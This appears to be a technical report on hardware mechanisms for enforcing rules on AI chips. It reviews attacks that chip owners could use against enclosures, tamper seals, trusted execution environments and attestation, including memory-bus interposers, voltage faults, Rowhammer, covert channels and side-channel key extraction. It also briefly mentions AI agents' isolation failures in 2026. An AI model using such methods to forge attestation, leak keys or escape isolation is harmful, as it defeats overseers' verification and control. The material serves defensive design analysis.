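IBM's defence depended on locked rooms and mostly honest staff, but an AI chip's owner controls the room and employs the staff. A guarantee processor would also accept outside commands, such as licence renewals, firmware updates and requests for signed reports. The owner could send it malformed commands, or valid ones in an order chosen to exploit it, without going near the enclosure. If outside parties kept the most powerful permissions, the owner would lack the access that the insider had in the 4758 case, but the commands open to the owner would still have to be free of flaws.

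Petrie and Aarne's plan for a small processor with a published design addresses part of this problem, but the rest may get worse with time. Anderson traces CCA's flaws largely to compatibility with earlier devices, and says that new operations required by Visa kept introducing weaknesses into bank modules. FlexHEG is meant to accept new rules for years after installation, so its designers would face the same pressure.

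The enclosure has held up well. Anderson and his students tried to break the 4758 from 2000 to 2005 and never found an attack on the hardware. He describes a successor, the 4765, as largely the same design with some of the bugs they found fixed. NIST, the American standards institute, certified the current model, the 4770, at Level 4 in *Certificate #4558* (2023). It set that certificate to lapse in September 2026 because it was retiring the old version of the standard. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) shows two versions of the card under review for the new standard, FIPS 140-3. One is a CCA version, so certification may extend to the software it did not cover in 2001.

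Petrie and Aarne found no public break of any Level 4 device on sale in 2025, all of which came from IBM or Private Machines. Neither company publishes much about its defences, and a state that had beaten them would have no reason to announce it. Other manufacturers' modules have failed in the same way as the 4758. In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found a programming error in a Gemalto module that let them install their own firmware and download all its secrets.

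### Heat, pipes and broken parts

IBM could encase the 4758's circuits in solid plastic because the card produced little heat. The same covering would trap the heat from a Blackwell chip, which can give off 1,200 watts. A layer thin enough to fit between the chip and its cooler would leave little room for overlapping tracks, and an enclosure around both the chip and the cooler would need holes to let the heat out.

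Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the holes with metal-coated foam, which would let air through but block a straight tool. A radio sensor would check for changes to the foam's shape. In liquid-cooled racks, the coolant inside the enclosure could circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall, so that no pipe from outside led directly to the chip. Nobody has shown that either arrangement survives a serious attack, and published tests of the radio technique have used only metal probes.

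Maintenance is harder to design around. Manufacturers of bank modules eventually moved the parts that wear out, such as batteries, outside the sealed core. In an AI server, the accelerator and its memory may be the parts that break, and the enclosure has to protect both. A larger enclosure is also more likely to contain a failed part. If 5% of chips failed each year, an enclosure around one chip would have a 5% chance of containing a failure within a year, and one around a 72-chip rack would have about a 97.5% chance (1 − 0.95^72).

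Manufacturers could put spare chips inside the sealed enclosure and leave broken ones there. Petrie and Aarne say this would be easier in Nvidia's NVL72 rack, where chips communicate through central switches, than in Google's systems, where each chip passes data to its neighbours and a dead chip disrupts the routes. An attacker who opened an NVL72 rack would reach 72 chips at once.

Tamper responses can also be triggered by mistake. A bank module that wipes itself in a false alarm needs new keys, but a chip that destroys itself has to be replaced. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a year would destroy 100 chips a year.

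### What a seal records

A tamper-evident seal avoids some of these problems, since it probably needs no battery and never destroys anything. Nuclear inspectors already use seals to check that nobody has removed material from a container.

*Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) describes the authors' attempts, with their team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, to defeat 198 kinds of seal. Defeating a seal means opening and reclosing it, or replacing it with a counterfeit, without being caught. The team devised 289 attacks and defeated every seal with low-tech methods. *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) extends the figures to 244 designs, about 19% of which had a role in nuclear safeguards.

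| Los Alamos results for 244 seals | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent at the container | 43 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Tools and supplies | $5 | $78 |
| Cost of each further attack | 9 cents | 62 cents |
| Time to devise a successful attack | 12 minutes | 2.3 hours |

Expensive seals were hardly better, as an extra dollar in price was associated with about a quarter of a second more work for the attacker. *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) describes a test in which 71 tamper-detection specialists did no better than guessing when they tried to spot a college student's tampering with consumer packaging.

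These figures overstate how easily an attacker would beat a careful inspector. Johnston and Garcia, in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, grade each defeat by the inspection it survives, from routine checks to laboratory forensics. They knew of no way to detect about 15% of the 289 attacks, so a sufficiently thorough inspection might have caught the rest. They also say that sponsors rarely paid for blind tests, and that seals are normally used alongside guards, fences and alarms.

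Petrie and Aarne accept that people can defeat seals, but think it would be hard to do so on a large fraction of a data centre's chips without detection. At the median rate, one person could defeat 10,000 seals in about 120 hours with $900 in materials, plus whatever time the work inside took, so time is not much of an obstacle. The difficulty would be working under cameras that someone else controls and leaving no visible mistake on any seal an inspector might later examine. If the owner controls the cameras, only the second difficulty remains.

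Johnston's team also proposed a better kind of seal. An ordinary seal has to store evidence of a break-in until the inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to remove it. An "anti-evidence" seal starts with a secret and erases it when opened, so the intruder has no evidence to remove and can't restore the secret. These seals are a cheaper way to apply the 4758's principle, but they share some of its problems, including batteries, false alarms and keeping secrets safe.

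### How many chips to inspect

An inspector cannot examine every chip in a large data centre, but a random sample can be enough to detect tampering. If the owner has tampered with a share f of the chips, and an inspector who examines a tampered chip notices with probability d, then inspecting a randomly chosen chip reveals the tampering with probability fd. The chance that n inspections all miss it is (1 − fd)^n, so the chance of detecting it is 1 − (1 − fd)^n.

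| Share tampered with (f) | Chance of noticing (d) | Detection with 300 inspections | Inspections needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 95% | about 300 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 78% | about 600 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 26% | about 3,000 |

For a given share of altered chips, the size of the data centre hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample, so 300 inspections do about as well among 100,000 chips as among 10,000. This supports Petrie and Aarne's argument, because an owner who needs thousands of altered chips will probably be caught even if inspectors are fairly poor. An owner who needs only a few is much harder to catch. With ten altered chips among 100,000, 300 perfect inspections would find one only about 3% of the time. O'Gara and colleagues give an example of this kind, in which clusters are secretly joined through a handful of chips.

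The formula also assumes that each inspection is an independent chance to detect tampering. The Los Alamos results suggest otherwise, since an attack that an inspector cannot see on the first chip will usually be invisible on the next 299. Suppose d = 0.5 means that there is an even chance that the inspector's equipment can detect the owner's method at all. Then an inspector who checks 300 chips catches the owner only about 48% of the time, and checking more chips cannot raise that above 50%. Using several inspection methods would help more than a larger sample. Some changes, such as a circuit altered before the enclosure was closed, would show up only through imaging of the chip itself.

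False alarms limit what the inspector can conclude from a positive result. If an inspector wrongly flags 1% of untouched chips, an honest owner has a 95% chance of having at least one chip flagged in 300 inspections. The inspector would need a second, slower test for flagged chips before accusing anyone, and the owner would have to let some of those chips leave the building.

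## What physical separation leaves connected: shared power, shared memory and update paths

An enclosure keeps tools away from a chip, but electricity, data, heat and new firmware still have to cross its wall. Moving a safety coprocessor off the AI chip's computing cores similarly stops some attacks completely but leaves others possible wherever the coprocessor and the cores still share power, memory or an update path.

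Attacks on TEEs that lack this separation show why it matters. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, called an enclave, from the rest of the machine, but the enclave shares cores and caches (small, fast stores of recently used data) with the code it needs protection from. In *Foreshadow* (2018), Van Bulck and colleagues read enclave data from a shared cache by exploiting the way the processor works ahead on instructions before it has finished checking whether to allow them. They recovered the key that signs SGX attestation reports, so they could pass off a fake enclave as a real one. Intel changed its processors' internal code to clear the cache when an enclave stops running, and issued new keys. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers since 2022 on flaws in the newer TEEs from Intel and AMD, and Nvidia's protected mode depends on one of those TEEs in the host computer.

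A coprocessor with its own core and cache is not exposed to attacks that read traces left in a shared core or cache. The H100 already has three small security and control processors beside its computing cores, and only one of them can read the chip's identity key, but all three are on the same piece of silicon as the computing cores. Even a coprocessor on a separate chip may share a power supply, clock signal, memory, bus, cooling system and update route with the AI chip it restricts.

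### Faults through shared power management

Modern processors constantly adjust their voltage and clock speed to save energy, often at the request of software. Lowering the voltage slows the transistors, and raising the clock speed gives them less time to finish each calculation. If software pushes either change too far, the chip reads the result before the calculation is finished and continues with a wrong value.

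Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo (2017), in *CLKSCREW*, used this against TrustZone, the TEE in the Arm processors of most phones. They tested the attack on a Nexus 6. It required a malicious driver in the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, but no physical access. The driver pushed the hardware outside its normal limits while TrustZone was running, and they worked out a secret key from the resulting errors. In a second attack, they made TrustZone accept code they had signed themselves.

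There was no simple fix. Loeb (2017) quotes the researchers as saying that the root cause was "not a specific hardware or software bug" but a series of design decisions, mainly that the same regulators serve both trusted and untrusted code. *Team attacks ARM TrustZone via power management software* (eeNews Europe) reports that random delays in the protected code would make faults harder to time, but might do little against an attacker who can follow the code's progress as it runs.

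Two years later Murdock, Oswald and colleagues, in *Plundervolt* (2019), did much the same to SGX on Intel Core processors from the sixth generation onwards. They lowered the processor's voltage through an undocumented control available to privileged software. A small reduction left the machine running normally but caused errors in some multiplications inside an enclave, which they used to recover RSA and AES keys. SGX encrypts enclave data in main memory and checks it for tampering, but this didn't help because the errors arose inside the processor, before the data reached memory. In December 2019 Intel released updates that let computer makers switch the control off, and attestation reports then showed whether they had done so.

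Intel could switch its control off because few customers needed it. Phones and data centres need power management, and data-centre operators routinely cap the power and clock speed of their GPUs. Both attacks also assumed that the attacker had full control of the operating system, which would be hard for a thief to get but which the owner of an AI chip normally has.

Information can also leak through a shared power supply. Lee and colleagues cite work in which one cloud customer's circuit monitored another's on a reprogrammable chip they were both renting, without anyone touching the hardware.

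### Flipping bits in a GPU's memory

For a decade, Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly reading nearby rows, was a problem of ordinary computer memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first such attack on a separate Nvidia graphics card, an RTX A6000 workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. The attack program needed no special privileges. It got past a defence in the memory chips that refreshes the neighbours of any heavily used row, because the defence can track only a limited number of rows at once.

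The attack flipped eight bits across the four memory banks tested, and a single flip was enough to ruin an image-recognition model. The model stored its weights as 16-bit numbers, and the flip changed the top exponent bit of one weight, which would multiply a typical weight by 65,536. The best of the five models tested fell from 80% accuracy to less than 0.1%. Flips in less significant bits had almost no effect, and none of the eight could do the same damage to weights stored as 32-bit numbers. The attack caused no flips on an A100 data-centre GPU or an RTX 3080.

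Error-correcting memory (ECC) stopped the attack. It stores a few extra bits with the data, enough to repair one wrong bit and detect two. On the A6000 it was off by default, and enabling it slowed AI workloads by 3 to 10% and took up about 6.5% of the memory. Nvidia recommended turning it on.

Two developments in 2026 made the attack more serious. *GPUBreach* (2026) aimed the flips at the GPU's page tables, the records that determine which memory a program may use. A program that corrupts its own entry can read and write other programs' memory. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) hit the important rows far more often than the decoy rows that divert the defence. It produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards with ECC off, 500 to 23,500 times as many as earlier attacks.

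With so many flips, some fall close enough together to defeat ECC. On an A6000 with ECC on, the team found 94 errors that the card could detect but not correct, and one triple flip that it miscorrected to a different wrong value without raising an alarm. Even the detected errors were useful to an attacker, because the card took about 10 milliseconds to stop the offending program, which had already used the corrupted data. After about four days of preparation, the attack took less than two minutes and gave an unprivileged program control of the host computer. The version based on detected errors worked only on hosts with the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, switched off. The version based on the triple flip worked even with the IOMMU on.

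The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) says the attack defeated ECC on all four cards, but the team tested only one card with ECC enabled. The other three belonged to a cloud provider that didn't let the team enable it.

Nvidia advised combining ECC with the IOMMU and monitoring error counts, and OSG (2026), a research-computing network, passed this advice on to its members in August. A driver update cannot fully fix the problem. The GPUThor team thinks a proper repair needs stronger error correction or memory that counts how often each row is used, and both require new hardware.

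These bit flips have not been demonstrated in the memory used in the H100 and other leading AI chips. GPUThor reports no flips on the cards it tested with high-bandwidth memory. However, it notes that data-centre GPUs such as the A100 use error correction of the same strength, so a triple flip would get through there too if someone could cause one.

Rowhammer could let the owner of an AI chip change data that the GPU's own rules put out of reach. Using it to take over the host computer would gain them nothing, since they already own it. A safety coprocessor would be exposed if it kept records in the AI chip's memory instead of its own private memory. A designer might be tempted to do this because the list of operation counts in the flexHEG proposal could reach 30 megabytes, a lot to store on a small processor. In that case, the coprocessor could store a cryptographic check value with each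 entry and keep the key to itself. It could then detect random flips as tampering and stop the chip. ECC can't do this job because its designers meant it to catch accidental errors.

Within 18 hours, GPUThor caused the A6000 to record so many errors that it marked itself as eligible for replacement, and the team warns that dishonest customers could claim free cards this way. A regulator keeping a register of AI chips would face a similar problem if it accepted a chip's own fault report as proof that the chip was out of use.

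### What crosses an air gap

Some operators go further and disconnect a network from the internet, which engineers call an air gap. The best-known attack on such a network is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium-enrichment plant. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), by Falliere, O Murchu and Chien of the security firm Symantec, describes how it spread on USB drives and in the project files that engineers used to program Siemens industrial controllers. Infected computers on the same network passed newer versions of the malware to one another, so its makers could update it without an internet connection.

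Stuxnet changed the programs on the controllers and hid the changes from engineers who read the programs back. Some of its components carried valid digital signatures, made with private keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron. No network cable crossed the air gap, but the plant still needed files from outside, and the attackers put their code in those files.

The isolation failures of AI agents in 2026, including those the evaluation organisation METR investigated that August, were also failures of software and configuration.

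Information can also leave an isolated machine without any file or cable. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes the general problem through a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure the data can't reach the program's owner. Even if the obvious routes are blocked, the program can hide information in outputs it is supposed to produce, such as its bill, or in effects not intended for communication, such as how heavily it loads the computer. Lampson called routes of the second kind covert channels, and suggested that where closing them is too difficult, it may be easier to limit how much information they can carry.

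Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University have since measured many covert channels across air gaps. Three of their studies, *BitWhisper* (2015), *Fansmitter* (2016) and *PowerHammer* (2018), use heat, cooling fans and mains power respectively, the things a sealed coprocessor is most likely to share with its surroundings. The last column of the table is calculated for a 256-bit key, a common size for signing.

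| Channel | Highest rate reported | Time to send a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Heat between two adjacent computers | 8 bits an hour | 32 hours |
| Fan noise, picked up by a phone | 900 bits an hour | 17 minutes |
| Power use, measured at the building's electrical panel | 10 bits a second | 26 seconds |
| Power use, measured on the cable feeding the computer | 1,000 bits a second | about a quarter of a second |

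These rates are far too low to steal a large AI model. Copying one terabyte would take more than 250 years even at 1,000 bits a second. They are also too low for secretly joining two clusters, since NVLink carries about seven billion times as much data per second. Cryptographic keys, however, are short enough to steal at these rates.

A covert channel also needs code running on the isolated machine to send the signal and a device under the attacker's control to receive it. In an office, the receiver is hard to arrange because the attacker has to get a compromised phone or a tap into the building. In a data centre full of constrained chips, the owner can install any receiver they like, so the only obstacle is the sender, which would have to be malicious code in the coprocessor or a backdoor planted in its design. An owner who had managed either could already make that one coprocessor sign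 false reports, but extracting its key through the channel would let them forge reports anywhere.

### Rules for a coprocessor

Three design rules follow from these cases, and each has a cost.

The coprocessor should have its own voltage regulator and clock, which software on the AI chip or its host cannot adjust. This would rule out attacks like CLKSCREW and Plundervolt. An owner could still disturb the power supply physically, so the coprocessor also needs sensors that halt it when the voltage or clock leaves its normal range.

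This rule conflicts with the argument for putting the guarantee processor on the same silicon as the AI chip, because two circuits on one piece of silicon are harder to isolate electrically than two chips with separate supplies. Separate supplies also carry a risk. Lee and colleagues describe an attack on ordinary processors that kept a chip's internal memory powered while the rest shut down, so the attacker could read what the memory still held. A coprocessor should therefore erase its working memory every time it starts.

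The coprocessor should accept only a short list of fixed-length messages through a single connection. It should copy each message into its own memory before checking it, so that nobody can change the message between the check and its use. The IBM 4758 showed that a long list of commands can cause serious problems. The H100 only partly follows this design. According to Gu and colleagues, its control processor communicates only with Nvidia's kernel driver, but the security processor that holds the identity key also accepts requests from software outside the kernel.

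A flexHEG guarantee processor has to read large amounts of the AI chip's data to recompute samples, so it can't keep its traffic small. It can still treat everything it reads as numbers to check and never as instructions. Anyone who can put an interposer on the connection can get at the messages, so they need encryption and an integrity check.

Even a narrow interface can leak secrets through its approved output, a problem Lampson described. If a dishonest designer could choose eight bits in each daily report, perhaps in a field that is supposed to be random, the reports could leak a 256-bit key in 32 days. The remedy is to leave no free choices in the report, so that the verifier can predict or recompute every field, and to send it at fixed times so that its timing carries no information.

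**Authenticated updates.** The coprocessor has to check the signature on new firmware itself, because the firmware will usually arrive through the owner's computer. On the H100, the host's driver supplies some of the signed firmware each time the chip starts in its protected mode. Malicious firmware can still pass this check if it is signed with a stolen key. Stuxnet used keys stolen from Realtek and JMicron, and certificate authorities revoked the companies' certificates once the theft became known. A chip behind an air gap won't receive a revocation unless its owner passes it on, and an owner with a copy of the stolen key has a strong reason to withhold it. If the chip needs regular licence renewals, the issuer can put the list of revoked keys inside the licence, and the chip will stop working if the owner withholds the licence.

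## Reading the memory bus: TEE.fail and forged attestation

Nvidia's protected mode depends on a TEE in the host computer's main processor, and so does the version of flexHEG that could be ready soonest. The memory bus is the set of wires connecting that processor to the plug-in memory modules that hold most of its data. In *TEE.fail* (October 2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues put a cheap device on that bus and used what they read there to forge attestation for work on Nvidia GPUs.

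### How a processor vouches for a GPU

Nvidia's feature needs a type of TEE called a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the owner of the real computer can't read it. Intel's technology for this is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The customer loads a program and its data into the virtual machine, and the data-centre operator attaches a GPU to it.

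Gu and colleagues traced what happens next on an H100. Nvidia's driver, running inside the confidential virtual machine, agrees on a secret with the GPU's control processor and derives a set of keys from that secret. The two sides then exchange data through ordinary memory that the owner can see, so the sender encrypts the data first. The GPU decrypts it on arrival, because its cores can calculate only with unencrypted data, and keeps it in a region of its own memory that the host can't reach. The team also scanned the GPU's control registers from the host with the protection on. Of these, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 returned nonzero values, and Nvidia hasn't published what those registers do.

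The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves most of their metadata readable, so an owner could also see when the driver issues commands and perhaps reorder, repeat or drop some of them. Gu and colleagues reported this to Nvidia.

A remote party has to check both the main processor and the GPU. The processor supplies a signed report, which Intel calls a quote, with fingerprints of the software in the confidential virtual machine. Intel certifies the key that signed it and grades how well patched the machine is, with "UpToDate" as the top grade. The GPU supplies its own report, which a program inside the confidential virtual machine checks. The program follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate, checks with Nvidia whether any have been revoked, and compares fingerprints of the GPU's firmware and settings with the values Nvidia has approved.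 If everything matches, the user can let the GPU start work. When the security firm CENSUS tested this setup on Google Cloud, it used an Intel service to verify the processor and an Nvidia service to verify the GPU.

The GPU's report covers the GPU's own firmware and settings but not the host computer, so it shows only that a genuine, correctly configured H100 exists somewhere. The remote party believes that this H100 is doing the work in question because the processor's quote lists the expected software in the confidential virtual machine. If an owner can forge the quote, a valid GPU report is little evidence that the H100 is doing that work.

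### Equal data, equal ciphertext

Current servers encrypt their memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext (the encrypted form) until the key changes. Methods such as AES-XTS include the address in the calculation, so the same data encrypts differently at different addresses, but they include nothing that changes from one write to the next.

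Suppose a program writes a series of yes-or-no answers to one address, and "yes" always encrypts to 7F and "no" to C2. An observer on the bus sees 7F, 7F, C2, 7F. Without the key, the observer can't decrypt these values, but can tell that the first, second and fourth answers match and the third differs. An observer who learns one of the answers some other way then knows all four.

A signing key can leak in the same way, because signing uses secrets in small pieces. ECDSA, a widely used signature method, generates a fresh random number k for each signature and uses successive pieces of k to select entries from a table. If each piece is four bits, a 256-bit k requires 64 selections from a 16-entry table. An observer who has worked out which ciphertext belongs to which entry can recover k from the bus traffic.

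Whoever learns k for a single signature can then calculate the private key d. A signature has two parts, r and s, with s = (h + r × d) ÷ k, where h is a fingerprint of the message and all the arithmetic is done with remainders after dividing by a fixed prime number. The values r, s and h are not secret, so d can be calculated as (s × k − h) ÷ r.

The traffic between the processor and the GPU doesn't have this weakness. According to Gu and colleagues, each channel has counters that advance with every message, so repeated data looks different each time and the receiver rejects replayed messages. The two ends of a link can keep count together because the messages arrive in order. Memory is harder to protect this way because a processor may read blocks in any order, hours after writing them, so it would need to store and protect a separate counter for every block.

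The version of SGX in Intel's consumer processors varied the encryption with every write and could detect data that an attacker had altered or replayed, but it protected at most 512 megabytes. The server version protects up to a terabyte, about 2,000 times as much. Giving every 64-byte block an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte check value would add 256 gigabytes to a terabyte of data, and the processor would have to fetch and check those values along with the data. Intel chose deterministic encryption for its servers, without the integrity and replay protection. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) notes that Intel has discontinued the consumer version, partly because of its performance.

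A safety coprocessor has much less data to protect. Even flexHEG's 30-megabyte list of operation counts would be small enough for the older and stronger kind of encryption. A designer could also put the memory on the same piece of silicon as the coprocessor, which would leave no exposed bus to read.

### An attestation key for under $1,000

The TEE.fail team, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik LLC, attacked servers with fifth-generation Intel Xeon Scalable processors and AMD Zen 5 processors. Both use DDR5, the newer type of server memory. The team's interposer copied the traffic to a memory module into a logic analyser, an instrument that records digital signals. They bought the parts second-hand, assembled them with tweezers and simple soldering irons, and spent less than $1,000.

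Earlier estimates suggested that reading the memory bus required a well-funded laboratory. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) described such an attack, and Chuang and colleagues cite it for a cost of about $170,000. That attack used only the memory addresses that a protected program requested, which the processor sent unencrypted, whereas TEE.fail exploited the encrypted data.

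The attacker also needs control of the operating system. The interposer could monitor only one memory channel, and a server running TDX has at least 16, so the team altered the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. They also had to keep forcing that data out of the processor's cache, because data that stays in the cache never crosses the bus. An intruder would struggle to arrange this, but the server's owner can do it without time pressure.

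On the Intel machines, the team targeted the Provisioning Certification Enclave, a small Intel program that certifies the attestation keys of both SGX and TDX. They recovered its private key by observing it sign, which let them approve their own attestation keys and sign any report with no TEE running. The machines had the UpToDate grade, so a verifier who required every available patch would have accepted the forgeries. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the attack took about 15 minutes and that one forged quote contained nonsensical fingerprints and still passed at the top grade.

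The AMD result was narrower. Zen 5 processors can hide ciphertext from the host's software, but an attacker can still read it from the memory bus. TEE.fail extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptography library, running in a confidential virtual machine, but not the key that signs AMD's attestation reports.

### Passing Nvidia's check without a TEE

Chuang and colleagues then attacked dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running ordinary software inside TDX, with a GPU if needed. They ran the software with no TEE protection and presented a forged Intel quote. For the GPU, they presented a genuine attestation report from a different computer as if it were their own, and the combination passed verification. They demonstrated this on a tool for hosting programming notebooks and on a chat interface for a language model.

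Nvidia's signing keys stayed secret, and the borrowed report was authentic. The attack broke the link between the two reports, which depended on Intel's report. An owner of constrained chips wouldn't need to borrow a report, since it has plenty of genuine GPUs that can produce them.

For the software version of flexHEG, this means that a regulator could receive a correctly signed record of approved monitoring code that never ran. The effort needed to do this across a data centre depends on what the regulator checks. Sakurai explains that Intel's certificate ties each key to one machine's identifier. If a regulator accepts any valid Intel signature without checking the identifier, an attacker could use one stolen key to forge records for the whole data centre.

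If the regulator expects a separate identity from every server, the owner has to repeat the attack on each one. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs with eight in each server has 12,500 servers. At 15 minutes each, the attack would take 3,125 hours, or about a month for 20 people sharing perhaps $20,000 of interposers. Fitting and removing the interposers would take more time, but even several times as much labor would cost little compared with the cluster. The owner no longer needs the interposer after extracting the key, so an inspector who came a week later would find ordinary memory modules.

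TEE.fail did not reach the memory inside the GPU package. An H100 keeps its working data unencrypted in this memory, which is stacked beside the computing cores and has no slot for an interposer. Reaching its wires would mean opening the package and probably ruining the chip. None of the three attacks on the memory bus in 2025 touched this memory, so they are no evidence that a constraint enforced entirely inside the package would fail, but nobody has shown that such a constraint would survive an owner willing to ruin some chips.

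### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two attacks on DDR4, the previous generation of server memory, came out a few weeks before TEE.fail. WireTap came from the Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers, and Battering RAM from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, notes that neither attack needed a software bug or an exotic laboratory.

| Attack | Memory | What the device does | Cost | What the attacker gains |
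|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Copies encrypted traffic | Under $1,000 | An Intel SGX signing key, in under 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | $50 | Read and write access to SGX memory, an Intel key used for attestation, and a way round AMD's attestation |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Copies encrypted traffic | Under $1,000 | The Intel key behind SGX and TDX attestation, and application keys on AMD |

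Battering RAM interferes with memory traffic as well as observing it. Its interposer maps two addresses to the same place in memory, so the attacker can reach protected data through the address the processor doesn't protect. The attacker can also save encrypted data and put it back later. The processor still decrypts the old data, because the key and the address are the same and nothing records when the data was written. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack affects all systems with DDR4 memory, particularly those running confidential workloads in public clouds.

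SecurityWeek reports that the researchers had earlier carried out a similar attack, BadRAM, with $10 of equipment. Intel and AMD responded with firmware that checks for duplicate addresses when the computer starts. The Battering RAM interposer evades this check by behaving normally during start-up and redirecting addresses only afterwards. A safety coprocessor's tests of the surrounding hardware would have the same weakness if they ran only at start-up, since the owner could change the hardware's behaviour once they had finished.

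### Out of scope, but for whom?

Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks like TEE.fail out of scope, and neither treated it as a flaw to repair. In its notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel acknowledged that the method extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and to Xeon 6. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because the attack is out of scope.

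This is a fair answer to a customer who rents a server from a large cloud company and mostly worries about a hacked operating system, a flaw that lets another customer in, or an administrator with a remote login. The Ritual post, though critical of the cloud companies, describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control. An attacker would have to bring an interposer in, fit it to a server and take away the results unnoticed. A provider that attacked its own customers this way would also risk its whole business if one employee talked.

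Even for that customer, putting physical attacks out of scope means the operator has to help secure the chip. This weakens the separation that Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a TEE as providing, between the party that runs a chip, such as Microsoft, and the party that secures it, such as Intel.

The exclusion also fits poorly with Nvidia's design, which encrypts the connection between processor and GPU in case someone taps it. An owner who finds that connection well protected can instead attach the interposer to the memory bus a few centimetres away, which Intel and AMD don't promise to defend.

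The vendors' answer assumes a trustworthy operator, so it fails when the owner is the party under constraint. Some blockchain networks already let strangers join by presenting a valid attestation, so their security depended on the TEE resisting the owner of each machine. The WireTap team used a forged attestation to join the test network of one of these, Secret Network, and received a secret that its members share. In the later work, Chuang and colleagues took a key from a Secret program's protected memory and used it to get the network's master key. That attack didn't involve Intel's attestation key, so better protection for that key alone would not have prevented it.

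According to the Ritual post, every network that published a response either already vetted its operators or started to. A regulator trying to constrain a particular chip owner can't rely on vetting unless it moves the chips into someone else's building.

### Repairs and workarounds in 2026

Intel told the TEE.fail team that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors through microcode, the updatable low-level instructions inside a processor. Fixing the flaw therefore requires new hardware, and Sakurai, writing in September 2026, thought waiting for it was unrealistic. Servers bought in 2025 will probably remain in use, with the flaw, for years.

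Most of the follow-up work tries to establish who has custody of a machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft published by three Intel engineers in July 2026, defines a format in which an owner signs a statement that it owns the machine with a given unique number. A verifier compares that number with the one in Intel's certificate. AMD has a comparable arrangement for registered cloud companies, and the group Proof of Cloud sends people to confirm which machines are in which data centre. Sakurai's TEE Anchor lets any organisation vouch for its machines, whether they use Intel, AMD or Arm technology, and adds about five milliseconds to a check.

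These schemes stop an attacker from passing off their own server as one of Google's. Sakurai's threat model explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the endorsing organisation's machines, but the owner of constrained AI chips has exactly that access. Such an owner could truthfully sign that the servers are its own and then attack them. A location check that relies on attestation has the same problem.

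A regulator could still borrow part of the idea by keeping its own register of processor identifiers. Keys stolen from machines outside the register would be useless, and two servers answering with one identity would be easy to spot. The register would not protect against the use of a key stolen from a registered machine. To prevent that kind of theft, the regulator would need an independent party to run the data centre, or at least to control who opens the servers.

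Physical security alone doesn't protect attestation on AMD's older chips either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret from which each chip derives its attestation key. With that secret, an operator could forge reports without physical access to the server.

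## Side-channel leakage from a certified security chip: EUCLEAK

A safety coprocessor that keeps its memory on its own silicon has no exposed bus for an interposer to read. It still uses its private key every time it signs a report, and that calculation takes time, draws current and gives off a faint electromagnetic signal. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, recovered signing keys from this signal on Infineon security chips that had passed some of the strictest tests for such hardware.

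### Timing a signature

The signature method was again ECDSA, in which anyone who learns the one-time secret number k behind a signature can calculate the private key. An attacker who learns only a few bits of each k can also get the key, given enough signatures.

To sign, the chip multiplies a fixed point on a mathematical curve by k. Simple code works through k one binary digit at a time and skips any leading zeros, as a person multiplying by 0047 would, so the chip finishes sooner when k starts with more zeros. An attacker can therefore time many signatures and keep the fastest, which used unusually small values of k. Each signature gives one equation linking its k to the private key. A standard technique called lattice reduction then finds the private key that makes k small in all of these signatures.

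In *TPM-FAIL* (2019), Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues used this method against Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), the security components that store keys and sign attestation reports in most computers. On Intel's version, they needed 78 signatures whose k started with four zero bits, 35 with eight, or 23 with twelve. In each case, the known bits add up to somewhat more than the 256 bits of the key (for example, 78 × 4 = 312). Only one k in 16 starts with four zero bits, so collecting 78 of them took about 78 × 16 = 1,248 signatures.

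| TPM | Attacker's access | Signatures | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Administrator on the same machine | 1,248 | 4 minutes |
| Intel | Ordinary user on the same machine | 15,042 | 18 minutes |
| Intel, in a VPN server | Client connecting over a network | 44,032 | About 5 hours |
| STMicroelectronics | Administrator on the same machine | About 40,000 | 80 minutes |

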